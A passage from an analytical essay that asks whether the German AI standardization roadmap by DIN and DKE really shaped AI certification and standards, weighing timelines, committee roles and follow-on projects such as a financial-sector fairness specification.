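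The certification work is also older than the roadmap. In early July 2019, Fraunhofer IAIS was already leading a project to write an inspection catalogue for certifying AI, according to its *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2019). Researchers from Bonn and Cologne were drafting the catalogue, and the BSI was taking part. The economics ministry and DIN founded the Steering Group a month later. Most of the main partners of Zertifizierte KI were therefore working on certification before the roadmap's first recommendations.

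The order of events is similar for European standards. The Commission named its ten subjects in May 2022, seven months before the second edition came out. CEN and CENELEC had also published their own AI roadmap. Europe would very likely have ended up with a standard on risk management even if DIN and DKE had never listed the need for one.

The roadmap may still have had an effect. It can change an existing project, and its list of agreed priorities can help a German delegation argue for a particular requirement. DIN's information technology committee gives international standards the highest priority and writes national ones mainly to prepare international proposals. If the roadmap worked as intended, much of its influence would therefore be in ISO or European documents. Two of the roadmap's group heads also have leading roles in the German AI committee. Peter Deussen, who led the group on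 basic topics in both editions, chairs the committee, and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug helps lead its working group on applications.

To show this kind of influence, DIN would have to say which German proposals came from the roadmap and what happened to them in the international committees. The brochures only match needs to projects, and don't record who proposed a project or what the German experts changed in it. ISO/IEC 42006, for example, appears under three of the six recommendations.

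The evidence that the roadmap had an effect is stronger for smaller German projects that began after it. The second edition added a chapter on financial services, and DIN has since listed a specification on the fairness of AI in the financial sector. DIN also ran a project to check whether existing standards suit AI, with pilots in the car industry, medicine and mechanical engineering. The federal government had already asked for such a review in 2018, but the roadmap was at least the means of carrying it out. DIN's lists still call for some caution, because one of the new specifications it connects with the roadmap is about reporting surplus food digitally.
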